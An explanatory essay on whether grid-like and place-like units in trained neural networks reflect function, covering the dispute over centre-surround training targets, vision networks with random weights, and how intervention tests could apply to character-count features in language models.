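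The group then repeated the comparison in three kinds of network. One takes place-cell activity as its input and does not path-integrate, yet it developed the same grids. So even in these experiments, path integration was not necessary for grids to form.

### How the target shapes the grid

The hidden units have to reproduce the place-cell pattern through a single layer of weights. According to Sorscher and colleagues' theory, they do this most efficiently by using the waves that are strongest in the correlations between target patterns at different places.

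For plain Gaussian place cells of width σ, the strength of a wave of frequency k is proportional to exp(−σ²k²). The strongest "wave" is then the one with k = 0, which is constant across the room and has no pattern. A centre-surround curve has the form

P(d) = a exp(−d²/2σ²) − b exp(−d²/2s²),

where d is the distance from the preferred place, σ the width of the centre and s that of the surround. Suppose the surround is twice as wide as the centre and cancels it exactly when one adds up the curve over the whole floor. The constant wave then has no strength, and the strongest waves repeat about every 6.5σ. That is 78 cm for a centre of 12 cm and 157 cm for one of 24 cm, so whoever chooses the width of the target also chooses the spacing of the grid.

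Waves of this length exist in every direction, and requiring activity to be nonnegative helps to select three of them. Three waves 60° apart add up to a hexagonal pattern with values from −1.5 to 3, while two perpendicular waves add up to a square grid with values from −2 to 2. Setting negative values to zero therefore distorts the hexagonal pattern less than the square one.

### Eleven thousand networks

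In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete argued that grids in such networks come from choices like these and not from path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the architecture, the training method and the form of the target. They counted a network as successful if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8.

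The McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) reports that nearly 90 per cent of the networks learned the task, and about 10 per cent of those had grid-like units. The researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so a broader search would probably have found a smaller share with grid-like units.

The target made the largest difference. Networks that had to output plain coordinates, or a distance and an angle, learned to path-integrate without grids. So did networks with Gaussian targets. Only one kind of centre-surround target, and a few close relatives of it, produced lattices:

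| Place-cell target | Sorscher and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Square grids if the fields are broad | No lattice better than smoothed noise |
| Centre-surround, negative activity allowed | Irregular patterns | – |
| Centre-surround, no negative activity | Hexagonal grids | Hexagonal grids for a narrow range of settings |
| Centre-surround, several fields of different sizes | – | No grids |

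Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the earlier papers described a centre and surround of equal height, while the published code scaled the two to the same total. With equal heights, a surround twice as wide as the centre has four times the centre's total over the floor, so the constant wave is the strongest again. Networks trained on the target as described did not develop grids. In a dense search of other heights, one of 1,086 runs had better grid scores than runs with the code's target usually had, and two repeats of that run from different random starts did poorly.

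The last row of the table most weakens the comparison with the brain. Real place cells vary in the size and number of their fields, as Eliav and colleagues found in bats, and lack the inhibitory surround. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the surround but gave the simulated place cells an average of four fields each, with widths from 6 cm to 1 m. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared.

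The networks also did not develop several grid modules. Almost every one had a single grid spacing, which grew with the width of the target. The spacing therefore depended on a chosen setting and could not be a prediction about animals.

One result seemed to favour the networks nonetheless. Nayebi and collaborators had reported that the activity of such networks predicted recordings from a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a less interesting explanation. The prediction is a weighted sum of the network's units, and a network whose activity varies in more dimensions gives the regression more material to fit. They measured this with the participation ratio,

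(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one direction. It is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. Architectures with a higher ratio did predict the mouse data better. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that this correlation is preliminary evidence, though two other groups found the same relationship in monkey vision and human hearing.

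### The reply, and grids without place-cell targets

The group behind the unified theory replied that its theory already covered these findings. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) dispute the reply point by point in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They say the group took their criticism as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning, when they object to presenting grids as a natural result of path integration if the target was built to contain them.

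Part of the disagreement is about how wide a range counts as robust. The reply showed grids for centre widths from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues had varied the width from 8 to 20 cm and found grids at some widths but not others, and they found the same when they repeated the experiment with networks as large as those in the reply. These results are compatible, since grids can be reliable within a narrow range and unreliable outside it.

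The reply also included new code in which Gaussian targets produced lattices, though square ones. Schaeffer and colleagues traced these to a different architecture that used dropout, which randomly switches off half of the relevant units during training. When they reduced or removed dropout, the lattices vanished but the network still path-integrated.

Both sides thus accept that the training target matters. Sorscher and colleagues call centre-surround outputs essential, although they mention only path integration and non-negative firing in their main claim. On the narrower question of whether path integration alone leads networks to develop grid patterns, the evidence favours Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that it does not.

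Later models have weakened the broader objection that grids appear only when someone designs the target to contain them. *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023) reports several grid modules in networks trained without their true position or an engineered place-cell target.

Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, obtained both grid-like and place-like units in a single network. Their network of 2,048 units predicts what the animal will sense next, using only the animal's speed, how far it has turned, and a noisy, partly masked version of the current sensory input. Each unit is either excitatory or inhibitory, as in the brain, a constraint known as Dale's law. After training, 58 units met the group's criteria for grid cells and 307 met those for place cells.

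The number of place-like units varied much less between runs than the number of grid-like units. Ten runs from different random starts produced an average of 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5) and 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19). The grid-like count also depends on the threshold. Wang and colleagues counted 58 units with a grid score above 0.3, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the count to 542. Schaeffer and colleagues used a far stricter threshold of 0.8, so the two studies' counts are not comparable.

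When Wang and colleagues removed Dale's law, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. Grids therefore still depend on choices other than the task, but Dale's law is a known property of neurons. Without retraining, the model also reproduced some findings from animals. For example, its grids broke into fragments in a maze of parallel corridors and merged after a wall was removed. Matching how an animal responds to a change is better evidence than matching its map, because nobody selected the network's settings to produce that response.

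### Place-like units in vision networks

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial cell types in networks that, unlike those in the first dispute, had never been trained on a spatial task. They tested three image classifiers: two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer. They tested each both trained and with random weights.

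A simulated agent visited 289 points on a 17 × 17 grid in a virtual laboratory and captured 24 views at each, 15° apart, for a total of 6,936 images. Luo and colleagues fed each image to a network separately, so the network had no memory of earlier views and no information about movement. They then fitted a linear decoder to predict the agent's location, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall, and tested it on views from new locations.

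The decoders did far better than chance on all three quantities when trained on views from only 30 per cent of the locations, or about 2,100 images. For location, chance means always guessing the centre of the square, which gives an average error of 38 per cent of the square's width. The decoders also beat chance when the network had random weights.

Views from neighbouring points look similar, and even random weights tend to turn similar images into similar activity. The activity therefore changes gradually as the agent moves, and a decoder that reads thousands of units can estimate the agent's position from a weighted sum of their activity.

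The same gradual change can produce place-like tuning. Luo and colleagues classified units by criteria from earlier work. A place unit, for example, had to have a field that covered at least 10 pixels of the activity map and at most half its area. Many units in both early and late layers of VGG-16 qualified as place, head-direction or border cells, and most had more than one kind of tuning.

To test whether these units mattered, Luo and colleagues removed those with the strongest spatial tuning, fitted new decoders to the rest and measured the error again. The error hardly rose even when they removed a large share of the units, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder raised the error more, but decoding was still possible. They conclude that spatial cell types are inevitable in complex networks and unnecessary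 for spatial knowledge, and that the search for such types "should now be relegated to history".

### What the removal test can show

The removal experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because a group of units can carry position information without any one of them being necessary. Suppose 100 units are the only source of this information, and each signals the position with an independent error of 1 cm. Their average has a typical error of 0.1 cm, which rises to 0.105 cm without ten of them and 0.14 cm without half of them. Refitting the decoder after each removal makes the loss look even smaller, because the new decoder can give more weight to the remaining units.

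The comparison with random removal is more informative. It shows that units with conspicuous tuning provide no more information about position than the others, so studying only the clearly tuned units can mislead. But the experimenters added the decoder. The networks classify images, and nothing in them uses the agent's position, so the experiment could not show what place units contribute to navigation.

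The journal eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with three reviews and an assessment that described the findings as "important" and the direct evidence for the conclusion as "incomplete". One reviewer pointed out that place and head-direction cells keep firing in darkness, whereas units that depend on the image would lose their tuning. The same reviewer suspected that distinctive patterns on the virtual walls had made the task easy. Another noted that grid cells are missing from the study and that training the decoders on the true positions indirectly introduces a spatial task.

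The third reviewer questioned whether the network units resembled real spatial cells. Place units whose tuning did not depend on heading were a small minority in the networks, unlike in the hippocampus, and the published examples were more weakly tuned than real place cells. Some border units seemed to respond to the view of a wall from one angle. When experimenters move a landmark, an animal's head-direction cells rotate together, including those that prefer directions facing away from it. Units that each respond to part of an image would not be expected to do this. The reviewer added that experimenters have also manipulated place cells directly, so the evidence for them includes more than tuning.

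In a provisional response, the authors say that the reviewers misread the networks as a model of the brain. They meant the networks as a null model, a baseline that the evidence for a special cell type has to exceed. They defend linear decoding as standard practice and plan further tests with blurred images and other rooms. The study is valuable as a baseline, but its title claims more than a baseline can establish. Showing that real place cells are superfluous would require recordings from animals to match the baseline, and the third reviewer's examples suggest that they don't.

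### From resemblance to function

A unit's resemblance to a biological cell type is weaker evidence of a function the more often it occurs in networks without that function. Suppose there is an even chance that an unfamiliar network navigates. If 90 per cent of networks that navigate contain place-like units and 10 per cent of the others do, finding such units raises the chance to 90 per cent. If 80 per cent of the others contain them, the chance rises only to 53 per cent. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that, by lenient criteria, the second case is closer to the truth for networks that process images of a room.

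The grid-cell dispute raises the opposite problem, because most networks that path-integrate have no grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues make the general point that different objectives can lead to the same tuning and that one objective can lead to many kinds of tuning. A researcher who doesn't know the other constraints on the system therefore cannot infer the objective from the tuning or predict the tuning from the objective.

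Researchers can still use these names. The third reviewer of the eLife study argues that "place cell" describes where a cell fires, not what causes it to fire or what it is for, and neuroscientists who disagree about the function still use the term. On this reading, a unit in a random network can be place-like without contradiction, but the name is not evidence that the system uses the unit to represent a place.

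Testing that further claim requires an intervention, and the two disputes suggest how to design one. It should act on the network while the network performs the task, and measure the network's own output without refitting anything. It should also include a control, such as removing equally many other units or directions. Substituting activity is a more specific test than removing it, since a network may do badly after a removal simply because its activity has become abnormal. In a path-integrating network, one could replace the grid units' activity with their activity at a point 20 cm further east. If the network uses these units to represent position, the position it outputs should move about 20 cm east.

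Gurnee and colleagues' removal and substitution experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku already meet most of these requirements. The claim that Haiku uses a character count therefore does not depend on a resemblance to place cells, so finding place-like units in a random network would not undermine it.

The disputes still bear on the ten individual character-count features. Neighbouring features overlap, so silencing one might change little even if the model uses that part of the signal. One could also run an untrained control by training a sparse autoencoder on a transformer with random weights, giving the transformer text with fixed line widths and plotting the features against the character count. If smooth, overlapping hills appeared there too, tuning curves would be weak evidence that training had produced a position code, although the removal and substitution results would stand. This control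 is worth running because Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a random GPT-2 could receive high-scoring labels.

No one has yet run this kind of intervention on the position features that Sinii and Balagansky found in open models. Since the weights are public, anyone could substitute one character count for another and check whether the line breaks move.
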